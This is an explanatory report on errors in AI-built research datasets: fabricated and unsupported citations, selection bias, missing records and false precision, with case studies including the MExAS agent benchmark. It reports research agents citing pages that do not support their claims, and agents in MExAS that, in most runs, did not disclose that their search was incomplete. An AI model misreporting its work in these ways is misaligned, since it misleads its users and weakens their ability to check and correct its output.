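Later measurements are lower. Amani and colleagues used nearly the same test in September 2026 and classified 1–2% of links as invented. Among the newer models, they classified 1 of 534 links as invented for GPT-5.3, 6 of 4,406 for Grok 4.3 and 121 of 6,790 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, their prompts came from everyday conversations, which probably produce links to well-known websites more often than research questions do.

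Their results also suggest that the test overcounts invented links. In people's ChatGPT conversations, 2.0% of the links that came from search results counted as invented, compared with 1.0% of other links. A model can hardly have invented a link that its search engine gave it, so many of these search links probably led to real pages that had since disappeared without being archived.

Research agents in two other tests also invented few sources. In the test by Onweller and colleagues, only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed to open. *BizSage* (2026) examined 20 literature surveys from each of several research agents. It found five invented references from InternAgent-1.5 and two from EvoScientist, but about 40% of InternAgent-1.5's real references came from unrelated fields. The people who ran this comparison were promoting their own system, which invented none.

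### Working links that do not support the claim

As invented links become rarer, unsupported claims make up a larger share of citation problems. Onweller and colleagues at the accounting and consulting firm PwC had 14 models write research reports and used another AI model to compare each claim with the page it cited. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. The cited pages supported a smaller share of claims, from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

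Allowing more searches increased the share of unsupported claims. When GPT-5.4 could use its search tools only twice, the pages it cited supported 79% of its claims. With a limit of 150 uses, they supported 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the supported share fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages.

A claim failed if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left the judge uncertain. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier uncited sentence in that passage, even those in which the model was only drawing its own conclusion. The true rates of support are therefore probably higher than the measured ones. A dataset with a separate quotation for every entry would avoid the second problem, because it would be clear which claim each source was meant to support.

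### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's Cabinet approved the draft policy in March 2026, and the government published it on 10 April for two months of public comment. Two weeks later, News24 revealed that several of the academic journals it cited were "completely fictitious" (ITWeb, *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted*, 2026). The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, ordered an internal inquiry, which confirmed the finding. He withdrew the draft on 26 April, saying that the failure had damaged the policy's credibility and was "not a mere technical issue" (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026).

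It is unclear how many references failed, since Malatsi spoke only of "various fictitious sources" and ITWeb of "several" journals. ITWeb calls the references AI hallucinations, and Schutters (2026) writes in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that someone used AI to draft the policy. These are journalists' descriptions, not official findings. AI is a likely explanation, but we cannot tell from the false references alone which tool produced them or whether it also wrote the policy's text.

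The failure to check references is better documented. In September Malatsi admitted, "We didn't interrogate the bibliography", which Whitehead (2026) used as the title of an article. Many researchers don't check either. Rao and colleagues cite a survey in which 87% of researchers said they always verify references that AI gives them, but 42% said they paste in reference data without checking it.

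The Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that the department could rework the policy, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). Whitehead (2026) reports in *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* that the public will not see a new draft before March 2027. The World Bank has left South Africa off its map of countries with a national AI strategy. Whitehead (2026) attributes this to the withdrawal in *South Africa Left Off World Bank's Global AI Strategy Map*.

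### KPMG's report on agentic AI

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published *Redefining excellence in the age of agentic AI*, which described how various organizations were using AI. According to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026), the Swiss bank UBS, Transport for London, Swiss Federal Railways and Britain's National Health Service told the *Financial Times* that KPMG had misdescribed how they use AI. KPMG removed the report in June 2026 and began an investigation.

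At least four organizations disputed what KPMG had written about them. The number of false claims may be higher, since a single description can contain several. It is unclear whether KPMG cited pages that did not exist or real pages that did not support its descriptions.

GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, found the errors and attributed them to AI hallucination. Constantin therefore concludes that KPMG used AI to help write the report. But GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, and people can also misdescribe a company without using AI. The evidence that AI caused the errors is therefore weaker than the evidence that the descriptions were wrong, which comes from the organizations' denials.

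The KPMG report stayed online for about eight months, while the South African draft lasted 16 days. This may be because false descriptions of real organizations are harder to spot than journals that don't exist. But two cases prove little, and a national policy also attracts more scrutiny than a consultant's report.

### Can the conclusion survive a false citation?

Conclusions in either document can still be right even when the citations are faulty. If several independent sources support a claim, losing one changes little. A true finding credited to the wrong author, such as the 3–13% attributed to Abbonato, needs only a new citation. Some policy statements don't depend on research at all. The South African draft included the principle that AI should benefit future generations as well as the current one, which is a value judgement that no journal article could prove or disprove.

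The reply is much weaker when the false claim was itself the evidence. An untrue account of Swiss Federal Railways is no evidence that AI agents are useful to a railway, though they may well be. If KPMG's advice depended on such examples, readers would need new ones before relying on it.

An entry in a dataset often has only one source, and a forecast may use the entry directly. One factor in Arnon's formula, for example, is the share of exposed tasks worth automating, which is 23%. If the source for that figure did not exist, the forecast would have no basis until someone found a real source. If the real source gave a figure half as large, the forecast gain would also be halved.

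A fabricated source also casts doubt on the claims around it. A proper check of the South African reference list would have caught the journals that could not be found, which suggests that nobody properly checked the other references either. Unsupported claims also tend to be less accurate. In the ChatGPT conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, claims that no retrieved page supported scored 2.84 out of 5 for accuracy, against 3.47 for claims with a supporting citation next to them. The gap is modest and another AI model gave the scores, but the result is a reason not to assume that a claim is true when its source is fabricated or doesn't support it.

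## Selection bias and missing records

Selection bias can make a dataset misleading even if every source exists and every entry matches its source. An auditor who checks only the entries won't notice the bias, because it comes from missing cases.

### A table of successful technologies

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how fast AI will spread through businesses. She asks a research agent for a table of earlier workplace technologies and the time each took to reach half of all firms. Suppose also that companies had launched 100 such technologies. The agent finds nearly all the ones that spread quickly, because journalists and economists wrote about them for years, but few of the failures.

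| Reached half of firms | Launched | In the agent's table |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 30 | 27 |
| After more than 20 years | 30 | 18 |
| Never | 40 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 49 |

All 49 rows are correct. But 55% of the technologies in the table reached half of firms within 20 years, and the true share is 30%. The size of the distortion depends on how much easier the quick successes are to find:

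odds in the table = true odds × (share of quick successes found ÷ share of the rest found)

The agent found 27 of the 30 quick successes (90%) but only 22 of the 70 other technologies (31%), so the odds of a quick success rose from 30:70 in the full set to 27:22 in its table, almost three times as high. A larger search with the same bias wouldn't help. With 1,000 technologies, the table would have 490 rows, and quick successes would still make up 55% of them. An agent that found half of each group would miss 50 of the 100 technologies but still get the correct share of 30%.

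The distortion also depends on which question the forecaster asks. Among technologies that eventually reached half of firms, the table shows 60% doing so within 20 years, but the true share is 50%.

The four technologies behind Arnon's adoption curve, including the personal computer, all succeeded. They are a reasonable choice for estimating how fast AI will spread if we assume it will spread widely, but they can't show how likely wide adoption is.

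Tables of adopted technologies also favor short lags among recent inventions. A technology invented in 2015 can appear in a 2026 table only if it was adopted in 11 years or less, while one from 1900 could have taken a century. Adoption would therefore seem to speed up even if nothing had changed. Asirvatham and colleagues found that the lag fell from about 50 years to about 5, and anyone who uses this finding should check how much of the fall could come from this bias.

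### Which records an agent can reach

Some records have disappeared or were never made. A bankrupt company usually shuts down its website, and a country that had no statistics office in 1950 has no official statistics for that year. Other records exist but are closed to agents. The BBC tells AI companies' software to stay off its pages, and companies differ in how far they comply. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots questions based on BBC articles in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, and three of the others almost never did.

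The language of the records also matters. Over two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day articles from six BBC services. The six chatbots they tested answered 79% of the Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89% to 91% in each of the other languages (English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish). Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, although they all read and write it fluently.

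The chatbots often answered Hindi questions from an English source on the same subject. For example, the BBC's Hindi service reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language shipping reports put the share at 10–12%. The English figure may be correct for a different period or group, but it isn't the one the question asked for. English Wikipedia was narrowly the most cited site for Hindi questions, with 3.1% of citations against 2.2% for the top Hindi site. Part of the accuracy gap also comes from subject matter, because BBC Hindi carries more local news, and the chatbots were less accurate on local news in every language.

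*Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental health questions, found large differences between products. ChatGPT gave an average of 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi, a language of Ghana, and a third of its Twi answers had no source. Perplexity gave between 8.6 and 10.2 in all seven languages tested. Only 3.3% of the citations for questions in Twi and Nepali were to websites with the country's own domain, compared with 38% for Japanese and Spanish.

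These were chatbots answering short questions. An agent building a dataset could search in the local language if its codebook required it, while a human team would need someone who reads Hindi.

### Which sources come first

An agent reads only some of the pages that a search engine returns, so the engine's ranking is a selection rule that the researcher didn't write. Suzgun and colleagues had three AI models classify 1,497 chatbot errors. In 39% of them, the chatbot had found nothing relevant, and in 33% it had found a different source on the same subject with different details.

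The model then chooses among the pages it has read. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) gave models the same documents in different languages and found that they cited the English versions more accurately, even when all the documents they were given at once were in one language. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that when sources in different languages contradict each other, both Western and Eastern models tend to disfavor the Russian source and, less consistently, to favor the Chinese one. A dataset these models build on a border dispute or a war could easily have the same bias.

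There is less evidence on whether agents favour well-known sources. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) separated the effect of an article's content from that of its named outlet, and reports that models prefer some outlets over others, with geographic skews. An agent's search terms may also lean towards material familiar from its training. *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics* (2026), in which an agent looked for patterns in a body of text, warns that the agent may pursue familiar patterns and leave others unexamined. This risk is plausible, but the paper did not measure it.

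The codebook can also cause selection bias. A rule that ranks official statistics first would make the entries more accurate, but statistics offices seldom survey the use of a product that hardly anyone bought. In the technology example, the rule would therefore remove even more of the failures and make the sample more biased.

### When the agent stops

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the most important skill for an agent compiling a list may be judging when the list is complete. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, November 2026) tested how well agents do this in closed collections, where the researchers knew every right answer. The ten collections held about 4,700 to 291,000 documents each, and around 5% of the documents were relevant to each task. One task was to find every medical paper that reported kidney injury as a drug reaction.

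| | Relevant documents found | Text processed, as a multiple of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol (OpenAI) | 63% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6-Astra (OpenAI) | 70% | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 82% | 2.56 |

The agents could usually recognize a relevant document. When Zhang and colleagues gave them 100 documents, half of them relevant, all three scored at least 92.9 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed documents and false finds. In the large collections, the two OpenAI models read a small sample, then wrote a program to filter the rest by keywords and similar cues, so they never read most of the documents. They found 80% and 84% of the relevant documents when searching a tenth of each collection, but only 48% and 53% when searching all of it. Opus 5.5 gave batches of documents to smaller models to read, and the share it found barely fell as the collections grew.

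One task shows how an agent's filter can bias the list it produces. GPT-6.1-Sol had to find the programs that a programming contest had rejected. It ran each program on the sample tests that came with the problem and looked into the ones that failed. But 221 of the 305 rejected programs passed every sample test and failed only on hidden tests, and the agent missed 197 of those. A researcher who used its list to study why programs fail would see few of the faults that sample tests don't catch.

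The user often gets no warning that the search was incomplete. In 184 of 200 runs with the OpenAI models, the final message did not mention it. Opus 5.5 disclosed in 72 of 100 runs that its results might be incomplete.

A simple remedy is to have a cheap model read every document, which is possible for a closed collection but not for the whole web. Zhang and colleagues did this with GPT-6-Luna, a weaker OpenAI model, and it found 81% of the relevant documents for $29, compared with $317 for Opus 5.5. More than half of what it returned was irrelevant, so another model or a person would need to check its list.

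Searches for academic papers miss far more. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best research agent found 21% of the papers that experts had cited on a topic, and three newer agents found at most 25%. Experts choose which papers to cite, so a paper they left out may still be relevant. In *ScholarQuest* (2026), all three agents found a smaller share when there were more papers to find. The best one found 41% when a question had 5 to 25 matching papers and 28% when it had 151 to 200. At those rates, it would find about 8 of the 20 papers on one topic and 50 of the 180 on another, so the second topic would look about six times as large as the first when it is nine times as large.

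### How rows drop out of an automated dataset

An agent's code may drop a case that the agent has already found. *Operating an Agent-Driven Dataset Factory* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes a system that published 14 datasets in about 82 hours in November 2026, at a cost of roughly $2.74 each, including failed attempts but not human labour. Each dataset poses a yes-or-no prediction problem, such as whether a regulator will reduce a penalty against a pipeline company. A language model found public records and defined the problem, then wrote code in a separate step to build the dataset. Ordinary software ran the code and checked the files. A model then reviewed whether the dataset matched its description, and no person approved individual datasets.

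One of them follows small firms that win a first-phase research grant from a US government agency. The task is to predict whether a firm will win a second-phase grant from the same agency within four fiscal years. According to the published description, "no outcome field is used to select rows". But the code dropped any firm that received an award of unknown phase during those four years, so whether a firm was in the dataset depended on what happened to it afterwards. Somebody predicting the outcome for a new applicant can't apply that filter, because the later awards don't exist yet. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did not measure how much the filter changes the results.

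The reviewing model had the code and a description of the population, but not the full published selection rule. It identified the exclusions and approved them, writing "Population matches the rule". It gave the reasonable justification that the code excluded firms with unknown phases instead of counting them as failures, which would have been worse. A separate AI review, using a different model, found the contradiction. Agents had completed prediction experiments with all 12 datasets they tried, including this one, without exposing the contradiction.

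In the second review, the reviewers also raised a concern that a recall with no date could be counted as no recall in a dataset on medical devices. The published documents did not mention this problem. The reviewers did not establish how often it happened.

Selection also occurred after the search stage. Of the 54 candidate datasets that passed it, 14 were published and 37 were set aside, 34 of those because the code to build them kept failing. A library built this way probably favours public records that are easy to process.

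### Moralizing gods and 490 missing values

The best-documented case of missing records being recorded as absences comes from a study that did not use AI, *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (Whitehouse, François and colleagues, *Nature*, 2019). It tested the "big gods" hypothesis that belief in gods who punish immoral behaviour helped societies grow large. The data came from Seshat, a databank in which researchers code historical societies century by century. LSE's summary, *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions* (2021), puts the coverage at 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years. Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that moralizing gods appear only after a society has reached about a million people, and so could not have caused the early growth.

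*Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined the public data and code of the paper it critiques. Of the 801 observations in the statistical tests, 490 (61%) were labeled "unknown" or "suspected unknown". The code turned all of them into absences, and the critiqued paper did not mention this. An earlier version of the critique, *Corrected analyses show that moralizing gods precede complex societies* (2019), counted only 12 known absences.

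| Moralizing gods | In the databank | In the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 299 | 299 |
| Absent | 12 | 502 |
| Unknown | 490 | 0 |

With the unknowns counted as absences, moralizing gods are present in 37% of observations. With the unknowns left out, they are present in 96%.

The gaps were also concentrated in small societies. Seshat's definition required written evidence of the belief, and small societies in the distant past rarely had writing. Places and centuries with a known value averaged 3.9 million people, compared with about 7,000 for those without one. Treating unknown values as absences therefore almost guaranteed that moralizing gods would seem to appear late. In Hawaii, for example, they first appear in the data when Europeans arrived and wrote down the islanders' beliefs.

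Whitehouse and colleagues tested whether societies grew faster before or after the gods appeared, measuring growth with a score for social complexity that combines population, territory, government and other features. Beheim and colleagues repeated the test, assuming that the gods were somewhat older than their first written record. They also ran it without the six regions where the gods arrived with conquerors or missionaries. Researchers conventionally treat a t value further from zero than about 2 as a real difference.

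| Regions | Gods' arrival moved back by | t | Faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0 years (original result) | −4.87 | Before the gods |
| All 12 | 100 years | 3.44 | After the gods |
| Six without conquest or missions | 0 years | −1.34 | No clear difference |
| Six without conquest or missions | 100 years | −0.46 | No clear difference |
| Six without conquest or missions | 300 years | 2.71 | After the gods |

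The reversal in the second row is less convincing than it looks. When an empire conquered a region, Seshat assigned the region the whole empire's population, so the recorded population of the Deccan in India jumped from 20,000 to 18 million within a century. Dating the arrival of moralizing gods 100 years earlier puts that jump after their arrival instead of before it. *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, by one of the original authors, argues that the critics mishandled gods that spread from societies that were already complex. In the other six regions, the result reverses only if the gods arrived 300 years earlier than the records show.

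Beheim and colleagues consider 300 years cautious, because their statistical model puts the gods' arrival 600 to 1,400 years before the first record. But they fitted the model to known values, nearly all of which record the gods as present, and had to extrapolate to small societies, for which they had hardly any data. Leaving out missing records can also cause selection bias. The reanalysis is strong evidence that the original data could not support the original conclusion, but much weaker evidence that the gods came first. In the 2019 version of their critique, Beheim and colleagues cautioned "against strong inferences" from its results.

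### The retraction and the later results

Whitehouse and colleagues had told their critics that they could treat a lack of evidence for moralizing gods as absence, given the nature of the historical record. They retracted the paper in 2021. According to the notice, which Retraction Watch (2021) reproduced, they should have labelled moralizing gods "absent" or "inferred absent" in parts of the dataset, instead of labelling them "unknown" and converting the unknowns during the analysis. They maintained that revised data still strongly supported their conclusions. Beheim told Retraction Watch that he objected less to the conclusion than to the lack of openness about how much data was missing. The critique was accepted nearly two years after it was submitted.

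The original team then reviewed the data with outside experts and published *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues, 2022). It again found that the largest increases in social complexity came before moralizing gods. In *Big Gods and big science*, a reply to commentators, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) attribute both developments to warfare and productive agriculture.

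The review changed many of the underlying values. Experts assessed 27 of the older, local religions in the sample and found at least some supernatural punishment of immoral behaviour in 18 of them, usually to a limited degree. They now infer that Hawaiians believed in some such punishment from about the year 1000, eight centuries before their beliefs were written down. The new study also measures several aspects of supernatural punishment instead of a single yes or no, so it differs from the old test in more than the missing values.

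Purzycki, Bendixen and Lightner (2023), in *Coding, causality, and statistical craft*, call the question unresolved and object that most of the missing values have merely become "inferred absences". Turchin and colleagues reply that more than 200 pages of tables give a written justification for each inference. Both sides have a stake, since several of the 2021 critics work on a rival database of religious history.

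### Three meanings of an empty entry

An empty entry can mean that the thing is known to be absent, that somebody searched and did not find it, or that nobody searched. Seshat Databank's *Moralizing Supernatural Punishment and Reward Reviewed Data Tables* show how a codebook can keep such cases apart. These entries are for Latium, the region around Rome:

| Question | Period | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
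| Was morality the gods' main concern? | 509 BCE–283 CE | Absent | Roman writings show that the gods punished only certain offences |
| Was morality the gods' main concern? | 3600–510 BCE | Inferred absent | Later Roman and neighbouring sources, projected backwards |
| Did the gods punish people after death? | 3600–265 BCE | Unknown | Evidence doesn't settle it |

An entry coded "absent" needs a source, just as one coded "present" does. The code "inferred absent" records a judgement, and here it is a bold one, because it projects Roman beliefs back some 3,000 years. A reader who disagrees can find the entries with that code and rerun the analysis without them.

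How much a failed search proves depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose an agent is recording which countries have an AI law. If a share p of countries has one, and the agent finds a share r of the laws that exist, then the chance that a country has a law after a search finds nothing is

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

Suppose half of all countries have a certain type of law, and the agent finds 90% of these laws in countries that publish them in English on well-organized websites, but only 40% elsewhere.

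| What the blank means | Chance that the country has a law |
|---|---|
| Known to be absent | 0% |
| Searched, laws easy to find | 9% |
| Searched, laws hard to find | 38% |
| Not searched | 50% |

If the agent records "no" in all four cases, the table will make countries with English-language websites appear to regulate AI more, even if they don't. Gap records let a user tell these cases apart, though the user still has to estimate r.

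Entries can also be filled without anyone searching for evidence. The 2019 critique examined 110 Seshat entries on religion and ritual in China's Middle Yellow River Valley and found that only 16 were independent observations. The other 94 repeated an earlier value without a new source. In one case, a scholar's personal message about a Shang dynasty ritual was the source for entries covering 3,000 years.

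## False precision

A researcher can record the best available guess and still mislead people by stating it more exactly than the evidence allows. Suppose historians estimate that a kingdom had about 3 million people in 1500, but the true number could be anywhere from 2 to 4.5 million. If it was really 3.8 million, a dataset entry of 3 million has an error of 0.8 million. If the historians' methods tend to undercount people everywhere, the dataset's whole population column is biased. An entry of 3,040,000 with no range is falsely precise, even though it is slightly closer to the truth than 3 million.

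### How figures become too precise

Extra digits often come from arithmetic. An agent that converts "about 5 million acres" into hectares gets 2,023,428, though the source supports only one or two digits. Readers can tell that a historical population figure is rough when it is rounded, but not after software multiplies it by something else. Agents can also copy unjustified digits from a source. In the trial on tax breaks, the Argentine ministry's figures for VAT relief in 2025 were given to the nearest 100,000 pesos, although the ministry published them before the year had ended.

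A missing range is harder to notice. "About 3 million" looks cautious, but a reader can't tell whether it means 2.9 to 3.1 million or 2 to 4.5 million. A range that is too narrow can be worse than none, because it suggests that someone has measured the uncertainty.

Some entries are interpolated, meaning someone calculated them from known values on either side. Suppose a country had 10 million people in 1800 and 20 million in 1900, and nobody counted them in between. An agent that assumes steady growth can fill in every tenth year, entering 14.1 million for 1850. The table then has eleven entries but only two observations. Statistical software that treats all eleven as observations will calculate growth of 0.7% a year with no deviation, even if a famine killed a million people in the 1840s.

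Blending vintages of a statistic, the versions published on different dates, also produces numbers that look like observations but aren't. Statistics offices release a first estimate of GDP growth within weeks and revise it for years. If the first estimate for a quarter was 2% and the latest is 4%, either can be the right entry, depending on the question, but a blended entry of 3% matches no vintage.

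### A model's memory of economic statistics

Research agents can look up statistics, but language models with web search still make some claims from memory. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested that memory in *Total Recall?*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve Board. They used one model, the original Claude Sonnet 3.5 from June 2024, without web access. They asked it for GDP growth, industrial production growth, inflation and the unemployment rate in each quarter since the 1940s. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers.

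In early attempts the model often gave a range or no answer. Crane and colleagues needed single numbers to compare with the official ones, so they told the model always to answer and never to give a range. A second prompt then extracted one number from each answer. These choices are reasonable in a memory test, but someone who built a dataset this way would discard the model's signs of uncertainty.

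The table shows the root mean squared error, in percentage points, for four of the decades. This measures the typical size of an error, with large errors counting for more.

| | GDP growth | Inflation | Unemployment | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 3.7 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 13.5 |
| 1970s | 3.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 7.6 |
| 1990s | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| 2010s | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.6 |

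The model reproduced unemployment and recent inflation very accurately from memory. It got the rough timing of booms and slumps in output right but missed many of the quarterly swings. Its errors were larger for earlier decades, but this may be only because the American economy was more volatile then. A model that smoothed every decade equally would make larger errors in the volatile ones, even if its recall were equally good for all of them.

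Crane and colleagues plotted 95% confidence intervals around the averages, based on how much the ten answers varied. For GDP growth, the ten answers had an average standard deviation of 0.79 points, which implies an interval of roughly half a point on either side. The typical error in the 1970s was seven times as large. The interval shows only where the average would settle if someone kept asking the same model the same question. A thousand repetitions would shrink it to about a twentieth of a point without bringing the answer closer to the truth. Crane and colleagues describe the intervals correctly, but an agent that copied them into a column headed "95% range" would present the model's consistency as accuracy.

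The model also supplied figures for quarters up to 2027, although its training data ended in April 2024. Its written reasoning treated these as forecasts, but once software has extracted the numbers, they look the same as figures for past quarters.

### Mixed vintages and neighbouring quarters

To find out which vintage of GDP growth data the model remembered, Crane and colleagues asked it separately for the first release and the fully revised figure. They then calculated which weighted average of the two published figures best predicted its answers to each question for 1980 to 2019.

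| The model was asked for | Weight on first release | Weight on revised figure |
|---|---|---|
| Revised figure | 41% | 59% |
| First release | 66% | 34% |

With these weights, if a quarter's growth was first published as 2% and later revised to 4%, the model's answer for the revised figure would tend towards 3.2%, though individual answers were often well away from that. Crane and colleagues suggest that the model mixes the two figures because much of its training text discusses GDP growth without a clear date, so it could not have learned which version of the figure the writer meant.

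There is weaker evidence that the model also blended neighbouring quarters. Crane and colleagues told it not to use later data, then checked whether its errors for one quarter were related to the next quarter's surprise, the gap between actual growth and professional forecasters' expectations. A simple comparison showed no relationship. After they controlled for current growth, recent growth and the forecasters' expectations, each extra point of surprise in the next quarter was associated with an estimate about 0.16 points higher for the current one (in data since 1990, excluding 2020). They call this preliminary evidence of smoothing.

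A model can also be wrong about when data became available. Crane and colleagues asked one to imagine that it was a particular day in 2014 or early 2015 and to name the latest month for which each of 13 statistics was available. For inflation, the worst of the 13, more than half of the answers cited unpublished data on under 7% of days. But the errors fell on different days for different statistics, so on 20% of days at least one of the 13 had this problem. A researcher who asks a model what policymakers knew at the time would therefore often get some information that was not yet available.

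Sonnet 3.5 is now several generations old, and Crane and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lopez-Lira and colleagues that found more accurate recall, so the size of the errors depends on the model and the prompt. An agent can avoid most of the problem by looking up each figure and recording its release date. If the codebook specifies only "GDP growth, 1994", the agent doesn't have to do this, and two careful agents could fill the same column from different releases of the data.

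### A growth forecast built on a model's guesses

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) uses a model's guesses as the inputs to a forecast. For each of 100,000 user conversations with Claude, Anthropic had Claude estimate how many hours a competent professional would need for the work without AI and how many minutes the user had spent on it with Claude. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and Claude cut the time by about 80%. In one extreme case, Claude guessed that users had finished 4.5 hours of curriculum planning in 11 minutes.

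Anthropic then matched the conversations to the US government's list of tasks in each occupation and added up the gains:

total gain = sum over all tasks of (task's share of US wages × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI))

An 80% time saving means the work goes five times as fast, which counts as a gain of 1.61, the natural logarithm of 5. To get a task's share of wages, Anthropic multiplied the occupation's share of all US wages, an official statistic, by the task's share of the working week, another of Claude's guesses. Anthropic counted tasks that did not appear in the conversations as zero.

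For illustration, if AI cut time by 80% on tasks that make up 11% of wages, the total gain would be 0.11 × 1.61 ≈ 0.18. Spread over ten years, that is about 1.8% a year, which matches Anthropic's result. Anthropic wrote that AI could increase annual productivity growth "by 1.8%", but it meant 1.8 percentage points, which is enough to double the recent growth rate. The gain adds up to nearly 20% over the decade, so it shouldn't be listed in the same column as Acemoglu's gain of 0.9 to 1.6% for a whole decade.

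Anthropic checked Claude's guesses in two ways. First, it reworded the question and compared the answers for 1,800 conversations, which gave correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. Like the repeated GDP questions, this measures consistency. The second check was more informative. It used 1,000 software tasks for which the developers had recorded their advance estimates and how long the tasks took.

| | Developers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
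|---|---|---|
| Correlation of rankings | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Correlation of times (log scale) | 0.67 | 0.46 |

Anthropic's conclusion that Claude was only slightly worse than the developers is true of the rankings, which is impressive because Claude saw only the title and description of each task. The gap is wider for the times, which the forecast uses. Squaring the correlations in the second row shows that the developers' estimates accounted for about 45% of the variation in actual times and Claude's for about 21%. The test covered only software work, and it did not check Claude's guesses about how long people spend with AI or how they divide their week.

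Multiplying every guess by the same factor doesn't change a correlation. If Claude had guessed twice the true unaided time for every task, both correlations would be the same, but correcting the guesses would cut the forecast from 1.8 points to about 1.0. Anthropic did find that Claude tended to overestimate. It also warns that Claude can't see the time people spend checking and fixing its work after a conversation ends. If that doubled the time spent on every task, the forecast would again fall to about 1.0. Anthropic lists randomized trials that found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and one that found none. The forecast would be about 0.9 points a year if the saving on every task were 56% instead of 80%, and about 0.2 if it were 14%. Most of these trials tested older models on narrow tasks, so they don't show that 80% is wrong.

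Anthropic says the 1.8 figure is not a prediction. The calculation assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years and that the models never improve. Faster progress could make the true gain much larger. The sample consists of tasks that people chose to bring to Claude, presumably because they expected it to help.

The same publication also reports a smaller figure with one digit too many. A caption gives the matching rise in total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) as 1.08% a year, while the text gives 1.1% and a labour share of 0.64. But 1.8 × 0.64 is 1.15, and a result of 1.08 would require a share of 0.60.

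### What happened to the 1.8

Anthropic (2026) returned to the estimate in January, using a million conversations and a million records from businesses that connect their own software to Claude. Anthropic had calculated the 1.8 as if every task succeeded. This time it had Claude judge how often it succeeded and scaled the time savings down accordingly. It also allowed for bottlenecks, since a teacher who plans lessons faster still has to spend the same hours in the classroom.

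| Extra growth in US labour productivity, points a year | Conversations | Business records |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Allowing for failed tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Allowing for failed tasks and bottlenecks | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If workers can instead shift their time towards the tasks that AI speeds up most, the estimate rises to between 2.2 and 2.6, before allowing for failures.

The 1.8 in the top row doesn't independently confirm the earlier estimate. A larger sample picks up more rare tasks, and Anthropic had to decide how many of them to count. According to a footnote, it left out tasks that made up less than 0.02% of conversations because this cut-off reproduced the earlier result. Without the cut-off, the estimate would have been about 5 points a year. Anthropic had reasons to use one. Its smaller sample had excluded most rare tasks automatically, and it is doubtful that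 AI speeds up a whole category of work just because 15 people in a million conversations used it that way. Still, the choice of cut-off changes the result more than any of the other adjustments.

An agent that entered "1.8 points a year" in a table of forecasts would be quoting Anthropic accurately, but the same method gives anything from 0.6 to about 5, depending on assumptions that can't be tested with the conversations. That range doesn't account for errors in Claude's guesses. Some conclusions don't need the exact number, since even 0.6 points a year would be a third of recent productivity growth.

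### How much computing power trained Claude?

Most AI companies keep secret how much computing power they use to train their models, so the published figures are usually outsiders' estimates. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were among the most capable in the world. Anthropic had made a similar correction in March 2025, when it told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶-operation model (Willison, 2025).

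In a LessWrong forum discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov explained how one of these estimates might have gone wrong. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, based on guesses about the price of running the models, how efficiently the chips work, how many parameters (adjustable numbers) a model uses at a time and how many tokens (words or parts of words) it learned from. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token.

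| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Operations, by the rule of thumb | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 × 10²⁶ |

Together, these two modest changes divide the answer by four, because the number of parameters enters the calculation twice. Nesov chose the revised guesses to fit Anthropic's announcement, so they may also be wrong.

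Nesov called the figure a guess from the start. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) begins with a warning that its estimates of AI developers' computing power are more tentative than Epoch's standard data. These warnings get lost when somebody copies the numbers into a spreadsheet that has no column for caveats.

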